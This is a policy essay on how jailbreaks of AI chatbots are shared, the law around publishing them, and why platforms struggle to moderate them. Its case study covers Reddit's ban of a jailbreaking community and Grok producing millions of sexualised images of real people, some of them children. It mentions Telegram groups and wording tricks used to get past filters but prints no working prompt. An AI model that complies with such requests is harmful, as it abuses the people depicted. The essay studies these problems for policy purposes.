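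In another line of cases, courts treat some text as a tool. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine had published a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The appeals court agreed that computer code is a form of speech, but upheld an order against posting the program because of what it did when someone ran it. A jailbreak is usually written in plain English, and anyone can read it as an argument or a story, but people post it mainly so that others can paste it into an AI system. It is hard to predict whether a court would treat it more like ordinary writing or more like the DVD program.

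Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields host platforms from civil suits and state prosecutions over what their users post, with exceptions that include federal crimes and intellectual property. Reddit therefore runs little legal risk in the US if it leaves a jailbreak up. It also runs little risk if it takes one down, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. In the EU, a host can lose its immunity if the post itself is illegal and the host knows about it but fails to act quickly.

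AI companies can't count on the same legal protection, because Section 230 covers information that comes from somebody else, and a chatbot's answer comes at least partly from the company's own model. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised this problem when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, but the Court decided the case without resolving the question.

### The legal risk for researchers

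The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, one of the two US laws that good-faith researchers worry about most, punishes unauthorized access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read it narrowly and ruled that a police officer had not broken it by searching a database for an improper purpose, because he was entitled to use the database. A researcher who types a jailbreak into their own account can make a similar argument. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue.

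The second law is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. Researchers already had an exemption for finding security flaws, and in the round that ended in October 2024 they asked for another to cover testing generative AI for bias and other harmful outputs.

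The Copyright Office took the researchers' concerns seriously but denied them an exemption from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It concluded that the obstacles they described came mostly from AI companies' control over their own platforms, such as the power to close a researcher's account, which an exemption wouldn't have changed. The decision didn't make jailbreaking illegal, but it left researchers without a clear assurance that it was legal. Their worry has some practical basis, because two months later Microsoft included a claim under the same Act in its suit against Storm-2139.

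Permission from the AI company removes most of this risk, so the exceptions in its usage policy are very important. Relying on permission also lets the company choose who tests its model, and perhaps what they may publish, which Pliny and others object to.

Even with permission, testers in the US can't legally try to make a model produce child sexual abuse material. OpenAI points out that this applies even to simulated material, so the company can't fully check its own safeguards. To address the same problem in the UK, the government proposed in November 2025 to authorize AI companies and child protection charities to run these tests.

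Researchers who only study how techniques spread face different restrictions. GitHub lets them collect public, non-personal information if they make any resulting publications open access. X prohibits automated collection without its written consent, and its January 2026 terms set damages of $15,000 for every million posts viewed in a day in breach of the rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, has said X's terms "will stifle independent research". A project like JailbreakHub would be much riskier to run on X than on GitHub, whatever the researchers intended to do with the prompts.

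## Why do host platforms find it hard to detect and remove shared techniques?

A moderator who has a rule against sharing jailbreaks still has to find the posts and recognise them.

### A story, a lesson or an attack?

A jailbreak that invents a character can look like the opening of a short story. If the poster explains why it works, it looks like a lesson, and if they add a screenshot and tag the AI company, it looks like a bug report. A single post may well be all three. A moderator can recognize a stolen card number by reading the post, but the harm from a jailbreak depends on what a model does with it, and the host usually doesn't run the model. The same post may also be harmless after the AI company patches the model.

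A moderator could test a posted prompt by pasting it into a chatbot. With ChatGPT, that would break OpenAI's rule against unsolicited safety testing, and a single refusal would be weak evidence that the prompt doesn't work. Most attempts with shared jailbreaks seem to fail. *PrompTrend* (2025) gives success rates of 2.8% for attacks found on Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub, far below what Shen and colleagues measured on the models of early 2023. At these rates, a host that removed every such post would put most of its effort into jailbreaks that rarely work.

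Software has trouble with context too. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) uses pairs of Reddit comments from the same discussion, where one comment broke a community rule and the other did not. A program that always answers "no rules broken" scores 50. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could write working software, but the paper reports that it scored only 54.1. The test is strict, because the program must also name the right rule, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

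Filters that guard AI models face a similar problem, and researchers have measured it more closely. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors that screen incoming text for prompt injections. On ordinary test data, one detector scored above 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. It also flagged about a third of a set of harmless texts on security-related subjects. The researchers tried every possible alarm threshold for the three detectors they had trained themselves, and no threshold kept the score at 0.95 or higher while flagging no more than a tenth of those harmless texts.

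Shire and Kim chose harmless texts that were difficult to classify, so the error rate of a third isn't typical of everyday text. But most text on a jailbreaking forum is difficult too. They also found that extra training on tricky harmless examples nearly eliminated the errors on texts written in the same style as the examples, but left most of the errors on texts from public collections. A host that tested its detector only on its own examples could easily think it had solved the problem.

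In tests on posts from the social network Bluesky, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that AI moderators came closer to human judgement as the written policy became more detailed. Mazzoni and Failla tested two systems and got generally better results from one of them when they also showed it past decisions on similar posts. So a host could improve its moderation by defining what it counts as a jailbreak and keeping a record of past decisions. Most hosts would have to start from scratch because their rules don't mention jailbreaks. Moderators also can't determine from even a very detailed policy whether a prompt still works.

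### A few posts among billions

Reddit users shared over 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *Reddit Reports Resurgence in User Bans over Copyright Infringement*. Nobody knows how many contained a working jailbreak, so the rates in the following calculation are invented.

Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of about 2.2 billion posts, or 22,000, shared a working technique, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other posts. It would correctly flag 19,800 posts and wrongly flag about 2.2 million. About 0.9% of the flags would be correct, so a reviewer would have to read roughly 112 flagged posts to find one working technique.

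In general, if *p* is the share of posts that contain a technique, *c* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is *pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, raising *c* barely changes the result, which depends almost entirely on *f*. For half the flags to be correct in this example, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 harmless posts.

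Hosts do better with more common violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts violent and graphic content at 0.15% to 0.16% of content views on Facebook in late 2025. That figure measures views rather than posts, but it is about 150 times the hypothetical rate used here for jailbreaks. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about one in ten of all Meta's removals was a mistake. If a jailbreak detector wrongly flagged harmless posts at the same rate as Meta's systems do, a much larger share of its flags would be mistakes, because jailbreaks are assumed to be so much rarer.

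The rarity of jailbreaks would be a manageable problem if they were easy to recognise. Reading 2.2 million flagged posts at 30 seconds each would take about 18,500 hours, or between 18 and 19 people working full time for the six months, which a company of Reddit's size could afford. Half a minute is enough to recognise pornography, but seldom enough to decide whether a long piece of role-play would get past a particular chatbot. At ten minutes per post, Reddit would need about 370 people.

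Reddit could instead remove everything the detector flagged. The 2.2 million wrong removals would add only about 1.5% to the more than 150 million posts and comments that its moderators and administrators removed in that period. But about 111 people would lose a harmless post for every working technique removed.

It is better to search only known jailbreaking communities. Suppose these communities produced 2 million of the posts and comments, and 1 in 200 of those shared a working technique.

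| Where the detector looks | False alarm rate | True cases found | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Reddit | 0.1% | 19,800 | 2,200,000 | 0.9% |
| Known communities | 0.1% | 9,000 | 1,990 | 82% |
| Known communities | 5% | 9,000 | 99,500 | 8% |
| Known communities | 33% | 9,000 | 656,700 | 1.4% |

The false alarm rate in the second row would almost certainly be higher in practice, because the harmless posts in such a community are also about jailbreaks. They include questions, jokes, failed attempts and complaints about refusals. At the rate that Shire and Kim found for difficult text, narrowing the search loses nearly all its benefit. Even in the best case, the host would find only 9,000 of the 22,000 techniques, because more than half of them are in other communities.

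The host could check a small daily sample of posts to estimate how much it was missing elsewhere, though this would not find most of those posts. Manickavasagam (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describes a way to weight such a sample towards risky and widely seen posts and then correct for the weighting, so that the estimate still represents the whole platform.

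The assumed 90% catch rate is also generous. Bluesky publishes its moderation decisions, so outsiders can check them. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) judged 27 of 1,000 random posts from 2025 to be harmful, and Bluesky had labelled only six of those. That is a catch rate of 22%, though with so few harmful posts the true rate could be well above or below that. All six were of kinds that software labels, mostly sexual or graphic images, and Bluesky had caught none of the 17 that needed a person's judgement.

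Labeling speed varied in the same way. The median delay was 5.5 seconds for a pornography label and 10.8 days for a threat label, though the median was 8.5 hours for posts that Bluesky took down altogether. Moderating a jailbreak is more like moderating a threat than a nude photograph, because someone has to read it in context. A label applied on day 11 does very little if a technique gets most of its attention in the first few days.

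### Copies and archives

Removing a post doesn't remove the copies people have saved. A host can compute a digital fingerprint of an image it has removed and block exact copies. This also works for text pasted unchanged, but users keep rewriting shared jailbreaks, and each new wording has a new fingerprint.

On GitHub, anyone can make a linked copy of a public project, called a fork, with a click. Tucker, Coogan and Pace (2024) explain in *Nuances and Challenges of Moderating a Code Collaboration Platform* that when GitHub disables a project over copyright, it leaves the forks up until it has confirmed that they contain the same material. GitHub has good reason to be careful, since other people's software may depend on the code and stop working without it. That reason applies less to a list of jailbreak prompts, because hardly any software depends on one.

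Some copies have no host platform that could remove them. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of people who make synthetic sexual images without consent, found guides on 4chan that linked to model-sharing sites and to torrents, which pass files directly between users' computers. 4chan can delete the guide, but a takedown request can't remove a torrented file from every computer that has it.

But old copies matter less than their number suggests, because a patch can stop a prompt that nobody rewrites. The people who revise a technique after each patch do more to keep it working, and there may be few of them. In *It Takes a Forum*, the ten most prolific named users on 4chan wrote 61 of the 100 posts that drew the most engagement from others. Banning a few accounts could therefore have a large effect, at least on a site with accounts. The same study found, however, that experienced users who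 posted anonymously wrote 8% of the posts and did much of the sharing of resources and organising elsewhere.

### Closed and encrypted groups

Closed groups and encrypted groups cause different problems. Discord can read the text in an invitation-only server, and Telegram can read its ordinary private groups. But as Singh and colleagues point out, moderators can't read everything and mostly review what people report. If all the members of a closed group want the jailbreak, none of them has a reason to report it, and there are no outsiders in the group who might complain.

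End-to-end encryption makes detection even harder, because only the members' devices can decrypt the messages. The host can't scan such a group and has to rely on a member coming forward. Weakening the encryption would also expose everyone else's conversations, which is a very serious harm to accept in order to catch jailbreaks.

Closed groups also make the problem hard to measure. *PrompTrend* first recorded 42.9% of its jailbreaks on Discord, but that figure can't include what people share in groups closed to researchers.

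Members still have to find the group, and the host can act on public invitations, but it has to do so quickly. One 4chan user quoted in *It Takes a Forum* complained that threads for two private messaging apps stayed up "for hours despite being banned". Another said the moderators had been banning people who reported a rule-breaker. These complaints come from only two annoyed users, but they describe a site where reporting doesn't work well even in public.

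Secrecy also slows the spread of a technique, as it did with the "Anarchy" prompts of 2023, so fewer people can copy it. Closed groups are a much bigger obstacle for host platforms than for AI companies, which can look for the technique in their own records.

### Other languages and coded terms

Automated moderation works substantially better in English than in most other languages, according to research reviewed in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Developers train language models on far more text in English than in other languages. Software that looks for keywords without their context misses real abuse and removes harmless speech that contains a listed word. Researchers who built hate speech datasets in 15 African languages noted cases of both errors.

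*Think Outside the Data* (2025), based on interviews with 22 AI experts, examines content moderation in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. It cites earlier reports that technology companies repeatedly failed to deal with ethnic hate speech in Swahili, while removing news articles in Tamil as dangerous speech. All this evidence concerns hate speech and other harmful content, and nobody seems to have measured the same gap for jailbreak posts.

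A host could translate posts before checking them. This may work better for jailbreaks than for insults, because translation probably preserves the meaning of long instructions better than that of slang. It would help less when people mix two languages in a sentence or write one language in another's script, as many multilingual people do.

Users can also disguise their words, but *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) found in tests with language models that heavier disguise generally made a message harder to understand as well as harder to detect, which limits its use for reaching newcomers. A small group with shared references can use more disguise, and Molas and Lopes had to read text, emojis and pictures together to work out what far-right users meant. A moderator who knows the community can learn to do this, but a contractor who sees one flagged message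 for half a minute probably can't.

### Who pays and who benefits

Even a host that could find every jailbreak would have limited reason to look. The host pays the reviewers and deals with the angry users, while most of the benefit goes to the AI company, whose model becomes a little safer, and to people who might otherwise have been harmed. Those people won't know that a takedown protected them, so they can't lobby the host to continue.

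How a host earns money affects how it moderates content. Tucker and colleagues explain that GitHub charges for accounts and computing regardless of what its customers store. It gains little from any one project, but it depends on the trust of developers, who object strongly when their code disappears. Telegram has promised in its moderation policy to "always favor the least restrictive measure possible", and Molas and Lopes describe moderation on Telegram and 4chan as focused mainly on child sexual abuse material. X is unusual because it offers Grok on its own site, so a jailbreak of Grok is partly its own problem.

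On Reddit, volunteers run each community and do much of the daily moderation. In a jailbreaking community, these volunteers are likely to be jailbreakers themselves, so they may conscientiously remove spam and illegal images but still regard a good new technique as what the community is for.

Hosts get more help finding copyright infringement than jailbreaks, because rightsholders expect to gain from searching for it. TorrentFreak reported that rightsholders sent Reddit 69,154 notices identifying 425,471 items in the second half of 2025. Reddit removed 217,787 of those items. US law also gives hosts legal protection if they respond properly to copyright notices, but no similar law covers jailbreaks.

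An AI company could still report posts voluntarily and tell the host whether the technique works, which is what the host most needs to know. But it could also use reports to hide embarrassing research about its product. Copyright owners have abused the copyright notice system in this way, and Reddit left up nearly half of the items in the notices it received. A host that accepted AI companies' reports would need to check them, so the reports would save it less work.

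Public pressure can change a host's priorities. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta removed more than 344,000 advertisements for "nudify" apps from Facebook and Instagram and sent legal warnings to 46 companies behind such advertising, even though this meant turning away paying customers. Unlike a prompt that makes a chatbot swear, these apps have identifiable victims and have attracted a great deal of attention from lawmakers.

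Outsiders cannot easily tell how hard any host is trying. The EU requires large platforms to publish reports on their moderation, in a common format since July 2025. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the first such reports from eight platforms and found problems with every one. X gave accuracy figures for only seven languages, although the EU has 24 official ones. YouTube reported that its automated tools caught almost none of the violations in users' content. This seems at least as likely to result from an odd way of counting as from a complete failure of the tools, but outsiders cannot easily check.

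### What a broad rule would remove

Banning everything that helps people get past a safety filter would spare a host many hard decisions, but could also remove tools with legitimate uses. GitHub made a similar mistake in 2020 when it took down youtube-dl, a free program for downloading online videos, after the Recording Industry Association of America claimed that it illegally bypassed copy protection. Developers protested that archivists, teachers and journalists used the program. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, then explained that it didn't bypass copy protection. GitHub restored it and now has lawyers and technical staff review every claim of this kind.

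A broad rule against posting jailbreaks would remove much of the material outsiders use to learn about AI companies' filters. Shen et al. and FAR.AI both relied on publicly posted material. Without it, customers and regulators would have to take a company's word for how well its filter works, a loss that counts of successful takedowns wouldn't show.

The strongest argument for a broad rule is that people can easily exploit a narrow one. Tucker and colleagues say that GitHub expects researchers to label dangerous code clearly, but anyone can write "for research only" above a jailbreak. A host can make this tactic less useful by looking at the material around the technique. A seller's price list, a request for pictures of a named woman or a set of harmful outputs is better evidence of purpose than a label. GitHub uses some automatic flagging for spam and relies on human reviewers for other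 violations. Human review suits these judgements but would be very expensive on a site with billions of posts.

Researchers can also publish their results and share the prompts only with people who identify themselves. That would protect most academic work but do less for hobbyists without a university address, who found many of the early weaknesses.

### When users need no technique

Takedowns on jailbreaking forums have no effect on people who download an open-weight model from which someone else has already removed the refusals. These people have no filter to get past, so they don't need the forums.

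10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies, which are usually smaller and easier to run on a home computer. People uploaded about 89 new originals a month before November 2025, and about 338 a month after someone released a tool that automated the work. The exact counts are uncertain because the security firm used an AI model to sort the results and didn't have people check a sample.

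An earlier study with a different method, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. A few very popular models pull that average up, and one person may download the same model many times. Only 16.5% of the models were marked as not for all audiences, and this mark warns visitors but doesn't remove the model.

10a Labs concludes that removing the original upload of a model barely reduces the model's availability, because others have already copied it to different accounts and sites. One major redistributor, which had published 936 repackaged models, no longer has an account on Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies of these models are still circulating. The conclusion is plausible, but 10a Labs doesn't report how many of the 936 are still available or how many people still download them.

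By the firm's own figures, three accounts, one of which has gone, made 52% of the repackaged copies. This suggests that Hugging Face would affect far more of the supply by acting against the other two than by pursuing over a thousand separate producers, at least until somebody replaced them. But one of those accounts has converted more than 26,000 models, most of them ordinary, so closing it would also remove many models that nobody objects to.

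Apps built on uncensored models are sometimes easier to judge than the models, because developers describe what their apps are for. 10a Labs found 1,643 such apps on GitHub and classed a quarter as openly malicious. The rest could serve good or bad purposes. About 110 mentioned Telegram, where a bot can offer an uncensored model to people who would never install one themselves. Telegram can remove these bots, and their less skilled users may then give up.

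Jailbreaks of closed models will remain somewhat useful, because the stripped models that are easiest to run are fairly weak. About two-fifths of the entries that 10a Labs found were small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, and none of those can match the leading models from Anthropic or OpenAI. One of these small models may be enough for a crude story or a simple scam message, but someone who wants expert help with hacking has more reason to look for a jailbreak of the strongest model available. A forum takedown can still hinder that search.

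For open-weight models, developers and computing providers have better opportunities for control than forums do. Before releasing a model, a developer can test and report how easily others could remove its refusals. Companies that rent out computing power to run models with the refusals removed can check who their customers are. Neither measure stops someone who already has a copy on their own computer.

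## What happened when Reddit and X acted?

On 18 December 2025, Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a community for sharing ways around AI filters that had over 229,000 followers, according to PiunikaWeb. Within two weeks, X users were getting Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to make sexualised pictures by the million, mostly of women. Reddit could only remove posts and accounts because it didn't control the models its users discussed. But xAI both made Grok and owned X, so it could change the filter as well as delete the pictures.

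### The order of events at Reddit

The technology magazine WIRED found a Reddit thread where people exchanged prompts for getting Google's Gemini to change the clothes in a photograph. One user had posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and another had replied with a deepfake. After WIRED alerted Reddit, its safety team removed the request and the picture, according to *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025). A spokesperson added that Reddit had banned the community. *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (Drecksler, 2025) names r/ChatGPTJailbreak as one of the communities involved and says that Reddit banned it.

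Drecksler's newsletter came out on 23 December, so WIRED published its findings within five days of the ban. WIRED probably alerted Reddit before the ban, because Reddit would have little reason to remove individual posts from a community it had already closed. But neither Mwende nor Drecksler dates the alert, and Reddit could have closed the community first and deleted the leftover files after WIRED's alert.

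Even if the alert came first, it may not have caused the ban. PiunikaWeb covered the closure the day it happened and didn't mention WIRED or the woman in the sari. It reported a complaint that Reddit had given the community no warning.

### Two explanations for one ban

Visitors to the closed community saw a notice that it had broken Rule 8, which forbids interfering with the normal use of Reddit. The spokesperson told WIRED that Reddit prohibits "nonconsensual intimate media, including the behavior in question", but was talking about the request and the deepfake. Mwende reports only that the community's ban was "under site rules". Reddit could have removed the two posts as nonconsensual intimate media and closed the community for breaking Rule 8.

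Some users guessed that Reddit was protecting its data-sharing deals with companies such as OpenAI. PiunikaWeb reports this as speculation, and the only evidence for it is the wording of the rule.

This difference leaves a cautious moderator of a similar community unsure what to change. Reddit's notice suggests that it regards sharing jailbreaks as interference, in which case a community devoted to them breaks the rules however well its volunteers behave. The spokesperson's words suggest that the deepfakes were the real problem, in which case a community could expect to stay open if its volunteers removed such pictures quickly.

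Closing the whole community also removed far more than pictures of women. Reddit could have removed just the thread and banned the people who posted in it, though it may have tried that before without success.

### Where did the members go?

On the day of the ban, PiunikaWeb wrote that Discord servers were "filling up with displaced Reddit users" and that some people were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. It gave no membership figures from before or after the ban, and a few hours is too short to see where a community has settled. To measure the move, researchers would need to follow the same people, or at least compare how many joined the Discord servers after the ban with how many join in an ordinary week.

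According to published figures, David McCarthy's Discord server and the one associated with Pliny the Liberator together have at most about a fifth as many members as the 229,000-member community Reddit removed, and Pliny's had been open since 2023. Other servers exist, and many of the 229,000 had probably stopped reading the community long before it closed.

Far fewer people write and revise techniques than read them. If a little over 1% of members posted techniques, as in the forum that Shen and colleagues studied, r/ChatGPTJailbreak would have had about 3,000 writers, few enough to fit in a few Discord servers. Most readers may therefore have lost touch with the community while most writers kept posting elsewhere. Studies of earlier Reddit bans tracked users closely enough to check for this kind of split.

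Some of the material may have stayed on Reddit. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch says in *Sexualized images on X* that people can find tips on Reddit for getting general-purpose chatbots to make non-consensual images. The group discusses Grok's part in the problem, so it was probably writing after the ban, but it may have had the closed community in mind.

### Two weeks of Grok

Grok has a public account on X. In late December 2025, users discovered that they could ask it to alter a photograph someone had posted, and it would publish the result. Many asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis and sexual poses.

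*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk, who controls both X and Grok's developer, xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

X first responded on 3 January by warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 6 January its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the pictures. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* counted at least 30 posts in two days in which Musk celebrated Grok's users and features. It also cites a CNN report that, before the surge, Musk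 had expressed frustration about restrictions on Grok's image and video tools.

These posts cast some doubt on the idea that a host will moderate AI content better if it also owns the model. X could have stopped the pictures, and a scandal would have hurt it, but it was also gaining traffic.

On 8 January X limited image generation through Grok's account to people who paid for certain premium features. Conger and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the number of images, but 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* called the paywall "pretty leaky". The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* reported that Grok's own website didn't require a login and that people could still use it to make nude pictures of others.

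On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The block also applied to paying users, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). PBS's *Musk’s Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* reported that X also promised to stop Grok from creating such images where they are illegal. Part of what the filter would refuse therefore depended on the user's location.

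### How many pictures were sexualised?

The Centre for Countering Digital Hate randomly sampled 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it judged 12,995 images in the sample (65%) to be sexualised, as a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows. The group therefore estimated that Grok had produced just over 3 million sexualised images in those 11 days.

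The estimate of roughly 23,000 images of children is scaled up from 101 images, about 0.5% of the sample. Chance alone could have moved such a small count by about a fifth in either direction, which gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. This range doesn't account for errors in judging age, and it's often hard to tell from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19.

Conger and colleagues at The New York Times instead ran 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January through two AI models, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. A third analysis, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), appeared on 5 January, while Grok was still posting these images in large numbers.

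| Analysis | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, chosen at random | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

The three results are closer than they look. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, and 81% of its 53% figure is about 43%, very close to the newspaper's figure. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate also counted men and children, and its broad definition included swimwear, sexual positions and fluids meant to look sexual.

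None of these percentages measures how many people had their pictures altered against their will. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate cautioned that it hadn't examined the original photographs or the requests, or determined whether the people pictured had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Indicator noticed that some of the people pictured were adult performers who had asked Grok to undress their own photographs to attract attention.

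Some later accounts claim more than the evidence supports. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That figure is an estimate based on 101 pictures, not a minimum. The campaigners' definition could also include a picture of a child in swimwear that doesn't meet a legal definition.

Another widely repeated number is the researcher Genevieve Oh's count of about 6,700 sexualised images. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gives it as an hourly rate, while Indicator gives it as the total for a day. The hourly rate must be right, or nearly so, because it works out at about 161,000 a day, which is close to the newspaper's estimated average of 200,000.

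The scale was new by any count. Conger and colleagues compare it with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, which held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok produced more images than that within hours, though the comparison isn't exact because videos take more work than still pictures.

### What changed after the limits

The public flood stopped, and after the January announcement Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still put women in other close-fitting clothes. It is unclear how much of the fall was due to the filter, because Indicator had predicted just before the second set of limits that the requests would probably die down as people lost interest.

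Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and each other, while pretending that the people in them had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reported that, between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised pictures in response to 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the picture would be used to degrade that person.

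The reporters tried again on 27 and 28 January, and Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67%, down from 82% in the earlier round. The drop may reflect a better filter, but two batches this small could differ that much by chance, and X didn't say whether it had changed anything in between. Of the 24 requests that failed across both rounds, Grok described only seven as inappropriate. Others produced a generic error, no response or a picture of somebody else, so it isn't clear that the filter caused those failures.

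ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all the identical or nearly identical requests. A month earlier, WIRED had used basic English prompts to get bikini deepfakes from Google's and OpenAI's chatbots in limited tests. OpenAI and Google may have tightened their filters since then. The models are just as likely to have refused because the Reuters reporters said the subject hadn't consented, which few real abusers would do. That Grok continued after such a warning is therefore more damning than the raw percentage.

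In April NBC News found dozens of sexualised images on X from the previous month that had been made without consent, according to NewsX's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Under Fire*. Users had got past the new safeguards with tricks involving wording and the order of steps. Comparing the dozens with January's millions can't show how far the problem had shrunk, because NBC was looking for examples rather than taking a sample. X replied that it prohibited people from using its tools to undress others.

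In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that Grok's website was still hosting the deepfakes. The pictures and videos disappeared from the site only after outsiders asked about them, and X removed posts that linked to them.

In July Mindgard's founder told Axios that people could make deepfakes of a particular person by adapting the technique that had worked on both ChatGPT and Grok. Grok repeatedly refused in Axios's own test, which suggests that the filter was stopping at least some attempts by then.

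### What regulators have decided

Nearly a year after the flood, the main British and European investigations have not produced a ruling. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, opened its investigation into X in January 2026. On 3 February it determined that xAI, the company that made the model, was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X*. Ofcom could still examine how X handled illegal pictures on its site, but not xAI's role, even though the two companies had the same owner.

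Ofcom found that some people who hadn't verified their age could still see pornography on X, and X then changed its systems, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case further by setting aside the duties that specifically protect children, though its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* says it has made no findings on them and may return to them. Ofcom is still examining illegal content and the handling of complaints. If it decides that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before making a final one, according to Ofcom's account of the process.

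The European Commission announced its own investigation on 26 January and had reached no outcome by 3 December. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

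If the Commission agrees, a host platform that builds a chatbot into its site will have to treat the chatbot's weaknesses as its own. That would go further than Ofcom's approach, because the Commission could ask why the filter was so weak as well as why X left the pictures up. It wouldn't affect Reddit, which didn't run Gemini.

Canada's privacy commissioner moved faster. Mullick (2026), in *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images*, reported in June that the commissioner had found that xAI broke Canadian privacy law by enabling non-consensual deepfakes. Privacy law suits such a case because it depends on what the company did with a person's photograph, so whether the company was acting as a host matters less.

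In the United States, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November. According to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026), the states allege that the company deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users and misled the public about its safety. No court has ruled on these claims. The federal Take It Down Act may not cover many of the pictures from January, since Indicator doubted that a bikini deepfake would qualify for removal, and the Act's removal duty was not yet in force then.

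### Plain requests and shared workarounds

X responded to the two states by blaming users. It said the people who tried to make sexual images of minors with Grok Imagine, its image and video tool, had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". xAI had already sued one user in July on similar grounds.

Some users certainly did this, but in January nobody had to visit a forum or copy a clever prompt. Users could upload a photograph and ask Grok to remove the clothes, as Fedorczyk explains in *Expert Comment*. A request that no filter is set to block isn't a jailbreak, so a host could have deleted every post about jailbreaking without preventing any of those pictures. The remedy was to build the missing filter, which only the AI company could do.

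X's statement may be more accurate about the most explicit material. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* reports that WIRED reviewed videos from Grok's app and website, including a cache of about 1,200 links, and found them far more explicit than anything Grok had posted on X. Reuters didn't ask for full nudity or sex acts, so its tests can't show whether a plain request would have produced them. Some people who made these videos may have needed a technique for getting around Grok's filters, and there were places to learn one.

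Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media had been watching one of those places, a Telegram group, for about two years. Its members looked for and shared ways around the filters of AI image tools, mostly to make sexual images of women without their consent, and showed each other the results. Grok was the latest of several products they had targeted, which led Maiberg to call such images "the cost of doing business with AI image generators".

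The Pixel Envy post objects to that phrase because it makes the abuse sound inevitable, when a company chooses how much its product will allow. The Reuters tests support the objection, since three rival chatbots refused requests that Grok mostly accepted. But Mindgard later got sexualised pictures out of ChatGPT too. Better design therefore seems to reduce the number of people who can make such pictures, but it doesn't stop the most persistent.

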